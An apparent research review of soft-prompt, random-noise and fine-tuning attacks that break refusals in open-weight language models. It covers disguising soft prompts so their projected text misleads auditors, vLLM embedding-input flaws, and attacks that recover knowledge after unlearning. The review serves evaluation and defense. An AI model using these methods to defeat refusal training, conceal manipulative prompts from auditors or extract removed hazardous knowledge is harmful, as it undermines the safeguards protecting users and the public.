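With q at 10%, one try succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of 20 independent tries succeeds 88% of the time. A company can use the first figure to estimate how often a model would misbehave if someone attacked it once. The second better reflects the risk from an attacker who has downloaded the model, because they can run it as often as they like without anyone closing their account.

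The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. If a model gives 20 harmless replies to a request, there is a 33% chance that the judge flags at least one and the researchers record a success. With 160 replies, the chance is 96%. Best-of-N is an attack that makes small random changes to a request and can try up to 10,000 versions of it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that many of the attack's apparent successes were mistakes by the judge.

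An attacker also has to recognise the reply that worked. Someone who wants an insulting poem can read 20 replies and choose the most insulting, but someone who wants technical instructions they don't understand may not be able to tell a correct reply from a plausible wrong one. Counting an attack as successful if any reply works, the most generous method, therefore overstates what such an attacker gains.

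Schwinn and colleagues reported a 100% attack success rate for Llama 2, while Li and colleagues later measured 49%. Differences in how they tested explain part of the gap. Schwinn's team allowed 20 chances, used one judge and took the best result. Li's team scored one final reply, required two judges to agree and counted a reply as safe if a judge failed to return an answer. The two teams also used different requests. Nobody has published a test that changes one of these conditions at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

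### Altering the request itself

Under the stricter standard, the in-place attack clearly outperformed the soft prompt. It succeeded on 72% to 79% of AdvBench requests, compared with 18% to 49% for the soft prompt. On 320 HarmBench requests, the ranges were 37.5% to 50% for the in-place attack and 17% to 39% for the soft prompt. Li and colleagues suggest their method does better because it can adjust every position in the request, whereas the soft prompt adds a few vectors and leaves the request unchanged.

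However, the comparison also favours the in-place attack because it allowed that attack up to four attempts at each request and the soft prompt only one. The in-place attack used a different target text for each attempt and tried again only after a failure. After the first attempt, its keyword scores on AdvBench were lower than the soft prompt's on three of the four models. On Llama 2, it scored 21.7% after the first attempt and 59.6% after the further attempts, against 40.6% for the soft prompt.

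Those scores have all the faults of keyword tests, and Li and colleagues didn't publish the judges' scores for first attempts. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of altering the request from the benefit of trying again. The in-place attack may well produce better replies from the start, but a soft prompt with four attempts would probably have scored higher too.

The in-place attack failed on all four models for 36.2% of HarmBench requests, compared with 4.6% of AdvBench requests. Some requests are evidently harder for any model to fulfil, perhaps because they ask for more specific content. A high score on AdvBench is therefore a poor guide to how an attack would do on another list.

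### Random noise

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) later questioned whether an attacker needs to learn the vectors. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, they added random numbers to the embeddings of a request and let the model reply. If the reply was harmless, they drew new random numbers and tried again. This is an embedding-space attack but not a soft prompt attack, because it involves no training and adds no vectors.

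The researchers tested it on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and compared it with five other methods, including soft prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and degenerate, and the researchers checked every reply it marked unsafe. Degenerate replies had no harmful content and were off topic, in another language or stuck in a loop. The table shows the percentage of requests that received at least one unsafe reply.

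| Model | No attack | Learned soft prompt | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 95 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 100 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 88 | 100 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 70 | 100 |
| Average | 48 | 81 | 100 |

The averages overstate how much the attacks add, because SmolLM3 and Mistral answered almost every request without any attack, which left little room for an increase. The other four models answered an average of 23% of requests with no attack and 79% with a soft prompt.

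The Mistral result is a reason for caution about the soft prompt scores in particular. Mistral answered 99 of the requests when the researchers simply asked and 70 when they added a soft prompt, so the attack was not working as intended. The vectors may have pushed some replies off topic, and those replies would have counted as degenerate. Dubey and colleagues' version of the attack may also have suited Mistral badly, since Schwinn and colleagues had reported 100% on a Mistral model of the same size. A method that switches off selected neurons had the same problem on SmolLM3, where it scored 85, 12 points below the score with no attack.

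The number of runs was also unequal. Every method started with 20 runs per request. On Qwen2.5, the soft prompt had broken 95 of the 100 requests after those runs, and noise had broken 93. The researchers then kept running noise, and the hardest request took 160 runs.

Giving each attack 20 runs still favours the noise attack, because it uses new random numbers each time and so amounts to 20 different attacks. A soft prompt stays the same from run to run, and the only variation comes from random sampling of the model's words. Dubey and colleagues observed that the methods they compared with their own usually produced the same kind of reply all 20 times, and that more runs didn't help. Schwinn and colleagues gave a soft prompt 20 chances by taking the vectors from 20 different points in training, which is closer to what the noise attack does.

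The noise attack still works. When the researchers asked each of the 100 requests 20 times without noise, Llama 3.1 gave an unsafe reply to only 8 of them. With noise, it gave an unsafe reply to all 100, after an average of 1.8 runs. Repetition and luck can't explain a difference that large. The result suggests that refusal training covers only a small region around the embeddings of real text, and that a model may stop refusing when its input moves away from that region in almost any direction.

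It is less certain how much the attacker gains from these replies. A reply counted as unsafe if it contained the requested material "in whole or in part", or if it repeated harmful content in a loop. Stronger noise also produced more degenerate replies. Several of the requests that succeeded only with noise were for a treatment plan for a named illness or a program that recommends investments. Models may decline these because the advice should come from a professional, and a bad answer is easy to produce.

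### Comparison with fine-tuning

The studies so far mainly compared soft prompts with other ways of changing the input. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several kinds of fine-tuning on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including some that researchers had trained to resist tampering.

*TamperBench* uses nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Two of these do so in the usual way, one by changing all the weights and the other by using LoRA. Another uses examples in French, and the other three use examples that include wording from known jailbreaks. Two more attacks fine-tune the model on ordinary books, to test whether harmless customisation accidentally weakens refusals. The ninth is a soft prompt attack, in a version that Schwinn published with Simon Geisler in July 2024.

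The team scored replies using StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own AI judge. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply is. A model could therefore average 0.8 by answering nearly all of the requests, some of them vaguely, so the average isn't the percentage of requests answered.

*TamperBench* also excludes any result where the attack cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, by more than a tenth of its original value. Without this limit, an attacker can reach a high score by producing a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge left. Full fine-tuning did this to Qwen3 8B when the researchers chose the settings for harmfulness alone. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

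For each combination of a model and a fine-tuning attack, the researchers tried 40 sets of settings and kept the most harmful result within that limit. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The strongest attack, fine-tuning on examples with a jailbreak that puts two of the model's objectives in conflict, averaged 0.84 and came first on 14 of the 21 models. Fine-tuning all the weights on plain harmful examples averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so the jailbreak wording added little. The other three attacks with harmful examples averaged between 0.76 and 0.79.

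*TamperBench* describes the soft prompt attack's effect on the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as comparatively mild. Schwinn and colleagues had found the opposite, but here the soft prompt attack was at a disadvantage. The researchers ran it with one set of settings taken from the earlier paper, while each fine-tuning attack had 40 tries to find good ones. Earlier work on ordinary customisation had already suggested that soft prompts need adjusting for each task. *TamperBench* shows that fine-tuning works reliably on small models, but it doesn't show how well a carefully tuned soft prompt would do under the same rules.

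*TamperBench* didn't tune the soft prompt attack because each run took about seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run. This seems to contradict Schwinn and colleagues, who had said soft prompts took less computing, probably because their 2024 comparison used one universal soft prompt for all the requests, while *TamperBench* trains new vectors for each request. If a run covered all 313 requests in StrongREJECT, each request took roughly one fortieth of the computing of a fine-tuning run. By this rough estimate, individual soft prompts would take less computing than fine-tuning for up to about 40 requests.

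Larger models don't seem to be safer from fine-tuning. In a smaller test with LoRA, Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, against 0.81. There is less evidence on soft prompts for large models. The 2024 test on Llama 3 70B is the only soft prompt test in these studies on a model with more than 9 billion parameters, and the best open-weight models today are many times larger than that.

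Two other methods need no gradient training. Prefilling, where the user supplies the start of the model's reply, depends heavily on the number of tries. Struppek and colleagues allowed many tries, and prefilling worked on nearly all requests to most models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used a single fixed opening, which worked on only 10% to 20% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Refusal ablation, which edits a model so that it can no longer represent refusal, worked on 85% to 97% of requests to the same model, although Kuo and colleagues counted a success if any of 96 edited versions answered the request.

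### Cost, skill and persistence

All of these attacks need little computing by the standards of AI development. Dubey and colleagues used a single data-centre graphics card and usually got a first harmful reply to a new request within a minute. Whether an attack takes a few seconds or a few hours on one machine will rarely decide which one an attacker chooses. The skill required and what the attacker ends up with matter more.

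To train a soft prompt, an attacker must be able to run gradient descent on a model's input. To use it, they need software that accepts vectors, and ordinary chat programs accept only text. Random noise needs no training but still requires access to the embeddings. Fine-tuning isn't trivial either, and the attacker has to find harmful examples to train on, which a soft prompt attack doesn't need. But many people fine-tune models for legitimate reasons, so the tools are well documented, and they work the same way whatever the examples contain.

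A soft prompt affects only the conversations that include it, and without it the model refuses as usual. Fine-tuning and refusal ablation alter the weights, so the change lasts and applies to every request. Whoever makes the altered model can publish it, and others can run it in an ordinary chat program without knowing how it was made.

Many people have already altered models to stop them refusing. Struppek and colleagues used a published model of this kind, altered by someone else, to write the openings for their prefill attacks. They explain that this spared the attacker the work of altering a model. For someone with little technical skill, downloading such a model is easier than any of the attacks in this section. That person has no reason to train a soft prompt unless they want to use a model that nobody has altered yet.

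Soft prompts leave the model's weights unchanged, which makes them inconvenient for attackers but more useful to researchers. Because the weights are fixed, there is little doubt that the answers come from the original model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it is harder to tell what the model already knew from what the examples taught it. A developer can also run thousands of soft prompt attacks on a model before release without storing thousands of altered copies.

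### The quality of the replies

A high success rate would matter less if the replies were poor. Schwinn and colleagues measured the replies' perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model and is often used as a rough measure of fluency. Replies under attack had lower perplexity than normal replies on every model, so the soft prompts didn't seem to make the text incoherent. However, low perplexity doesn't rule out poor replies, because repetitive text is also very predictable. Li and colleagues later found many empty or repetitive replies among the apparent successes.

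*TamperBench* has more informative figures, because its judge rated how specific and convincing replies were. Across the deliberate attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct, replies averaged 4.8 out of 5 on both measures. Smaller models had lower overall scores, but not necessarily because they were more resistant. After the attacks, Qwen3's base model with 0.6 billion parameters refused about as often as the version with 8 billion. It scored lower because it was less capable, which made its replies vaguer and less persuasive.

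Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether convincing replies were correct. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could count instructions as harmful even if the instructions would not work. The judges in the other studies also read the replies without testing them. The success rates therefore measure how often a model agrees to help and produces something that looks like help. How much a person could do with the answers depends mostly on what the model knows, and nearly all the models in these studies were small.

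## Can anyone read a soft prompt, or use it against another model?

Researchers can sometimes get a rough description of what a soft prompt does, but no method is reliable enough to show that an unfamiliar one is safe. Using a soft prompt against a different model is also hard, because its vectors fit only the model it was trained on. Ways around this include converting the prompt to text and, on some servers, sending the vectors directly.

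### Turning vectors back into words

The usual way to read a soft prompt is nearest-token projection. A program compares each vector with every row of the model's embedding table and prints the token whose row is closest. This recovers ordinary text exactly, because each token's vector is a row of the table. A learned vector usually matches no row, but the program prints the closest token however poor the match.

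The earlier toy example had three tokens, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Soft vectors at (1.5, 2) and (0.1, 0.5) both project to the token at (0, 1), but the first gives a French reply a probability of 0.92 and the second gives it 0.13. In a real model, infinitely many vectors project to each token.

Replacing each vector in an ordinary soft prompt with its nearest token tends to produce gibberish. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) gives an example from a soft prompt that makes Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, answer concisely. The nearest tokens were "London" and scraps of Bengali, Chinese and Korean. Their cosine similarity to the learned vectors was only about 0.09, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

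Gibberish at least warns the reader that the projection has failed. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a trainer can make a soft prompt project to almost any text they like. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and added a penalty to the loss:

L(P) + γ · distance(P, T)

T holds the embeddings of a text chosen in advance, and γ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the soft prompt P towards T. The team used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. The table shows the average accuracy with and without the penalty, and how closely the projected words matched the chosen text.

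| Task | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Match with chosen text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy but projected word for word to an instruction about drawing a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews as well as usual but projected to a line of computer code. Khashabi and colleagues also tried texts that described the real task, and accuracy fell about as much as it did with irrelevant texts. The projected text therefore gave no useful information about what the soft prompt did.

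GPT-2 is a small, old model, and the team made the search easier by starting each soft prompt at the embeddings of the chosen text. But the disguise reduced accuracy less on larger models. On two-grade film reviews, the relative loss was 1.2% on the smallest version of GPT-2 and 0.2% on the largest. The disguise worked poorly only for very short soft prompts. With four vectors, the match stayed below 60%. The same weakness exists in newer models, where the in-place attack of Li and colleagues uses vectors that project back to the unchanged request.

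*Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) reported that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing them with words can mislead. In the 2021 result, by contrast, the vectors stayed close to real words, probably because of the penalty. Without a penalty, training can move the vectors anywhere. A trainer can therefore choose to keep them near real words, and an auditor who looks only for vectors far from real words would miss them.

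A stricter check is whether each vector equals a row of the embedding table, allowing for rounding. A vector that matches no row did not come from ordinary text, so the auditor knows that someone learned or altered it, but not what it does.

### Asking the model what a soft prompt means

Later methods use the model itself to describe a soft prompt. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, ran a soft prompt through part of a model and copied the resulting internal values into a second prompt, which contained sample descriptions of other tasks. The model then wrote a similar description of the soft prompt's task. With Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, these descriptions often named the task correctly, and the method worked better for soft prompts that were better at their tasks.

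A developer could also use the method to find shortcuts that a soft prompt has learned by accident. In a well-known dataset of sentence pairs, certain words happen to occur with certain answers. Soft prompts for that dataset produced descriptions containing those words, and the model's answers then usually leaned towards the associated answers.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found the method fragile. Its results depend on which layer the values come from and which layer they go into. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 such combinations, and most produced nonsense. On a new collection of classification tasks, the method recovered none of the category names, even with the best combination the team found.

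Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B as a translator, using thousands of soft prompts paired with the category names for their tasks. It recovered 80% of the names for tasks it had not seen. A second translator, for more varied tasks, wrote full instructions. Some of its mistakes were more troubling than gibberish because they were fluent and gave an auditor no reason to doubt them. For example, it described a soft prompt for grading film reviews on a five-point scale as one for sorting text into invitations, requests for retweets and other information. Even a correct translation describes only the task, not how the soft prompt gets the model to do it.

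The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to put it in front of a question asking the model what it means. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* tried this with a soft prompt that made the model reply in Spanish. The model's attempts to describe it were all in Spanish, because the soft prompt also affected the descriptions. For the soft prompt that made replies concise, one answer was just "Rewrite."

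The answers improved when the trainer placed the vectors inside short phrases such as "Be ___" during training. The model then described them as "Be concise" and "Speak in Spanish". This is early evidence, from two instructions and one writing style on one small model. The method also needs a cooperative trainer, and an attacker has no reason to make a soft prompt readable. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing training methods do not naturally achieve faithfulness and scrutability, its two standards for readability.

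None of these projects tried to read a soft prompt that breaks refusals, or one designed to produce a false description.

### What this means for an audit

Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. It shows customers the projected text, which describes a fair process, but the vectors make the model mark down applicants from a minority group. Customers who try it on a few applications might not notice.

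An auditor who receives a soft prompt should treat any text extracted from it as a lead. The auditor can get better evidence by running the model with the soft prompt on many different inputs, including requests the model normally refuses, and comparing the replies with those it gives without the soft prompt. These tests can still miss behaviour that appears only on untested inputs.

Logs have the same problem if a server accepts vectors but records only the nearest tokens, because an attack can then look like a harmless request. The operator needs to keep both the vectors and the replies. The replies are still ordinary text, so people and programs can check them.

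### Moving a soft prompt to another model

A soft prompt with 4,096 numbers per vector will not fit a model whose embeddings have a different length. Even if the lengths match, the numbers mean different things in each model, because each model develops its own embedding table during training. When researchers used a linear map to carry learned vectors between models that connect text with images, the vectors ended up at the nearest ordinary word and lost the fine adjustments from training.

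A soft prompt is more likely to work on a closely related model. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's embeddings only slightly, so a soft prompt trained on the original has a fair chance of working on a fine-tuned copy. None of the studies in this section measured how often this happens.

Another option is to convert the soft prompt into text, which any model accepts. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) showed that this can work with a harmless experiment in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They gave Gemma 3 4B a new word, with an embedding trained to produce single-sentence answers, and asked the model for synonyms, one of which was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The same request also worked on Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to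 4.

Across seven simple behaviours, such as flattery or long answers, the learned words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The model's longer descriptions of those words closed 83%, and the best single synonyms closed 39%. But these behaviours are easy to put into words. On the more varied tasks that Kongsomjit and colleagues used, translated text scored only 32% as high as the soft prompts, though it also worked on OpenAI's closed GPT-4o mini.

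The translator causes only part of that loss. Its text did nearly as well as the original task instructions, so much of the soft prompts' advantage must come from something that a short instruction doesn't supply. Part of that advantage probably comes from the exact form of the expected answers, which training on hundreds of examples could encode in the vectors. There is also a more basic limit, which Genewein and colleagues found with coin flips: text can't always put a model into the same state as a soft prompt of the same length.

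Converting a soft prompt into text is a poor way to attack a closed model. If the soft prompt stops refusals, an accurate translation would be a written request not to refuse, and developers already train their models to resist those requests. Someone who wants a text attack would do better to search for one directly, as GCG does.

### Images as a way in

Many multimodal models, which take images as well as text, use an encoder to turn each image into vectors and place them among the token embeddings. An attacker can adjust an image, as they would a soft prompt, to make a chosen opening more likely. Each of a pixel's colour values has 256 levels, which is fine enough for gradient descent. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 of these values, compared with 81,920 numbers in the 20-vector soft prompt described earlier.

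This matters for closed models because many accept images. However, an image gives the attacker less control than a soft prompt, because the attacker can use only vectors that the encoder can produce from an image, and the service may resize or compress the image first. The attacker would also have to train the image on an open-weight model and hope that it works on the closed one.

### Servers that accept vectors

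Some of the software that companies use to host open-weight models lets users send embeddings directly. vLLM, a popular example, has an option that lets users send vectors through both the completion and chat interfaces and mix them with text in any chat message, according to its *Prompt Embedding Inputs*. SGLang, a similar program, lists embeddings among the inputs to its low-level interface. NVIDIA's *Inference Request* includes a field for a table of learned prompt vectors.

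NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents the feature as a way to protect privacy, because customers send numbers instead of words. This protects very little if the customer looks up the words in the model's own embedding table, as NVIDIA's worked example does, because the operator has the same table and can recover the text by nearest-token projection. An operator can therefore read an honest customer's prompt, but not an attacker's soft prompt. The server may also record the length of either prompt as zero tokens.

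With this option on, a hosted model loses the protection of a text-only service. An attacker still needs gradients, but can get them from a downloaded copy of the same model and then send the trained vectors to the host. One person with the right hardware could train a soft prompt, and others could use it without running the model themselves.

vLLM's documentation warns operators to turn the option on only for trusted users. The reason it gives is that vectors of the wrong shape can crash the server, and the security advisories are about similar faults, not about refusals. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, vLLM did not check incoming embeddings properly from version 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. A malicious file could crash the server and possibly let the sender run code on it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* says that an attacker needs no login,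 although the severity score on the same page assumes a low level of access.

The 0.11.1 fix only switched the feature off by default. OSV's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) explains that anyone who turned it back on was still exposed to crashes until version 0.13.0. More faults came to light in the summer of 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) reports that, before version 0.24.0, any authorised user could crash servers running certain models by sending a prompt made only of embeddings. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, reports that simultaneous chat requests could get malformed embeddings past an earlier safety check, a fault fixed in version 0.26.0.

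### What an operator should switch off

An operator who doesn't need prompt embeddings should leave the option off. The same applies to vLLM's separate option for embeddings that stand in for images, audio or video. Leaving that second option off does not stop users from sending ordinary images, so a multimodal service will still accept some continuous input.

vLLM's *Security* guide warns that an API key, which works like a password, protects only some of the server's addresses. Anyone who can reach the server can use the others without a key, including one that generates text and one that can update the model's weights. The guide recommends a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives requests first and forwards only those sent to approved addresses. But embeddings arrive at the same addresses as text, so a proxy that checks only the address will let them through.

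An operator who does need embeddings should accept them only from trusted users and run vLLM 0.26.0 or later. They should also keep vLLM's default 2-gibibyte limit on the memory one set of embeddings can use, because without the limit, a malicious file of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gibibytes.

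## Can a soft prompt recover knowledge that was removed from a model?

A soft prompt can recover knowledge that a developer tried to remove if that knowledge is still in the weights. Current methods of removing knowledge from a finished model usually leave much of it there. Keeping the material out of the training data works better, but an attacker can still put it in the prompt or train the model on it.

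### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Developers have three ways to stop a model from giving out particular knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model to decline the question, but the model still has the knowledge, which the attacks described so far can extract. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the knowledge, so that the model would answer incorrectly even if it didn't refuse. Data filtering removes the relevant material before training, so the model never learns it.

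Suppose a model can recite someone's home address. After refusal training, it replies that it can't share addresses. After successful unlearning, it gives a wrong address or says it doesn't know. If the developer had filtered every page with the address out of the training data, the model would not have learned it in the first place.

Unlearning appeals to developers because retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. But it is hard to check that unlearning worked, because a model that has lost a fact and one that still has the fact but is very unlikely to state it will both give wrong answers to an ordinary question.

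### Why a soft prompt can test unlearning

Schwinn and colleagues proposed using soft prompts to tell these two cases apart. The trainer chooses an opening that leads up to the answer but doesn't contain it. For a question about Harry Potter's owl, the opening might be "The name of Harry Potter's owl is". The trainer adjusts the soft prompt until the model is likely to write those words, then lets the model continue. The name "Hedwig" wasn't used to train the soft prompt, so if the model writes it, the name came either from the weights or from a lucky guess.

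If the trainer had put "Hedwig" in the opening, the test would show nothing, because the soft prompt could have learned to produce that word. Lucky guesses are harder to rule out. A model is unlikely to produce "Hedwig" by chance, but if a question has only four plausible answers, a random guess will be right a quarter of the time.

If a soft prompt gets the model to give a correct answer that can't be a guess, the knowledge survived the removal. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because another soft prompt or another kind of attack might have succeeded.

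### Fifty-five questions about Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. It was the only publicly available unlearned language model at the time. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers, along with openings that didn't give the answers away, and checked everything by hand. A program marked a reply as correct if it contained the right keyword.

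| Model and method | Replies per question | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked normally | One | 34.5 |
| Unlearned model, asked normally | One | 3.6 |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompt, final layer only | Several | 25.5 |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompt, several layers | Several | 30.9 |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling without a soft prompt | 100 | 27.8 |
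| Unlearned model, soft prompt and repeated sampling | Many | 38.2 |

For the "several layers" result, the team extended the usual attack by converting the outputs of earlier layers into words as well as the final layer's, in case the answer appeared partway through the calculation and then disappeared. This raised the score in every test, partly because it gave the attack more chances to answer each question. Most of the correct answers still came from the final layer, and the first 16 layers added nothing.

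Much of the knowledge was still in the model. With a universal soft prompt trained on a quarter of the questions, the model still answered 28.6% of the others correctly, so the attack didn't depend on training on the question being asked.

Longer soft prompts were worse at recovering removed knowledge, although extra vectors had helped when attacking Llama 2's refusals. When Schwinn and colleagues used only the final layer and trained a separate soft prompt for each question, the score fell from 20% with one vector to 14.5% with 20. Universal soft prompts did better than individual ones. The team think that an attack with too much freedom fits the required opening words too closely, so the model writes them in a way that doesn't help it recall what comes next.

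The test is too small to rank the methods. The best soft prompt scored 30.9%, or 17 correct answers, and repeated sampling scored 27.8%, or about 15, a difference of only about two questions.

### Why many tries can't be compared with one

The original model scored 34.5% with one try at each question. The unlearned model's 38.2%, in the last row, came from many tries at each question, and a question counted as correct if the answer appeared in any of them. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the unlearned model knows more about Harry Potter than the original did.

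Extra tries alone raise such a score, as they do in attacks on refusals. A fair comparison would give the original model the same number of tries. It would also include a model trained on no text about Harry Potter, whose score would show how many correct answers come from luck.

Schwinn and colleagues count this way because they think an unlearned model shouldn't reveal sensitive information even once. The argument is convincing for a phone number, because someone with a hundred candidates can ring them all. It is weaker for technical facts that the attacker can't check.

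Unlearning had made the right answers less likely, but many still turned up within 100 samples without any attack on the model's input.

### Made-up facts

Harry Potter is so famous that a model could learn facts about him from thousands of sources. The TOFU benchmark avoids this problem by using fictitious material that can't have been in a model's earlier training data. Schwinn and colleagues taught the material to Llama 2 7B and then made the model unlearn 1% of it, using two methods. Gradient ascent reverses normal training by raising the loss on the material to be forgotten. Gradient difference also keeps the loss low on everything else.

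TOFU scores a reply from 0 to 1 by how many words it shares with the correct answer. Without a soft prompt, the unlearned models scored 0.28 after gradient ascent and 0.26 after gradient difference. With a soft prompt, they scored between 0.49 and 0.54, and the number of vectors in the prompt made little difference. Universal soft prompts reached 0.52 on questions they hadn't been trained on.

These scores measure how many words match the right answer, so they don't show that half the facts came back. If the right answer is "The author was born in Lisbon in 1962" and the model writes "The author was born in Cairo in 1975", six of the eight words match and the reply scores 0.75, although both facts are wrong. A soft prompt that only got the model to answer in the expected style would therefore raise the score. The size of the increase suggests that some knowledge returned, but the Harry Potter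 test, which looked for particular names, is better evidence.

### Eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks

Those experiments covered three simple unlearning methods and one kind of attack. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much wider comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applying eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct. They measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed would get about 25% right.

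The team used five input attacks, which change only the text, and six tampering attacks. Three of the tampering attacks fine-tuned the model, two on biology papers and one on Wikipedia text. The others removed some weights, changed the values inside one layer, or changed embeddings. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Unlearning method | What the training does | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
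|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on the unwanted material only | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | Disturbs the model's internal values on that material | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | Does the same while attacking the internal values | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Makes the internal values resemble random noise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
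| ELM | Teaches the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Circuit breaking | Turns the internal values away from their old direction | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | Practises against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Removes the directions that the subject relies on most | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

The unlearning score shows how much of the target knowledge a method suppressed before any attack, and subtracts any damage to the model's other abilities:

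(drop on WMDP-Bio − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio score − 25%)

Circuit breaking lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 44 points and general ability by about one point. The difference, 43, divided by the 45 points between the original model's score and random guessing, is 0.96. TAR lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 42 points but general ability by 38, so the same calculation gives 0.09.

Against circuit breaking, the best text attack raised the score from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, four points below the original model's score. An evaluator who tried only text attacks would therefore have thought that circuit breaking had removed nearly all of the knowledge. TAR was the only method that held up against most of the tampering, but this is less impressive because its models could barely hold a conversation.

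Fine-tuning was especially effective. A single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those examples came from biology papers that the benchmark's creators had classed as harmless, so they can't have taught the model much of what it then answered correctly. Most of the knowledge must have been there already. (The paper describes all its fine-tuning attacks as taking 16 steps or fewer, although its own list includes some with 50.)

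The embedding attack resembled a universal soft prompt because Che and colleagues altered the embeddings of a short instruction and put the same altered vectors before every question. A statistical analysis of all the results distinguished the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers from every other attack, including this one. The embedding attack took more computing than fine-tuning, but much less than GCG.

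The researchers trained the vectors on 64 multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark, so the embedding results could also reflect a trick for spotting the right option. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. An attack that raised a model from 26% to 46% might therefore have recovered no biology knowledge. Fine-tuning on papers avoids this problem because they contain no multiple-choice questions, and it raised most of the models well above 46%.

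### What one attack reveals about others

Evaluators can't test a model against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues compared attacks across 65 models to see whether tampering could give some warning of them. When the embedding attack recovered a lot of knowledge from a model, text attacks tended to as well. The same was true of changing internal values, removing weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.

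Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a more useful upper estimate. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of its two versions recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack. An evaluator could therefore use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of how much a text attack might recover.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, then supplied a text attack that it kept secret from the researchers who built the unlearned models. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. Tampering results were otherwise less predictive than before, and only those from removing weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still clearly predicted which models the secret attack would break. Tampering results from WMDP-Bio predicted little about a different set of biology questions.

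All 65 models came from Llama 3 8B, and 64 of them came from only eight training runs, each saved at eight stages, so the patterns may not hold for other models.

A soft prompt is a useful first test for an evaluator checking whether knowledge was removed from a model, because it leaves the weights unchanged. If it recovers knowledge that the model could hardly have guessed, the unlearning has failed and the evaluator can stop testing. If it recovers nothing, the evaluator still has to try fine-tuning, which often finds knowledge that can't be recovered by changing the input.

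### Leaving the material out

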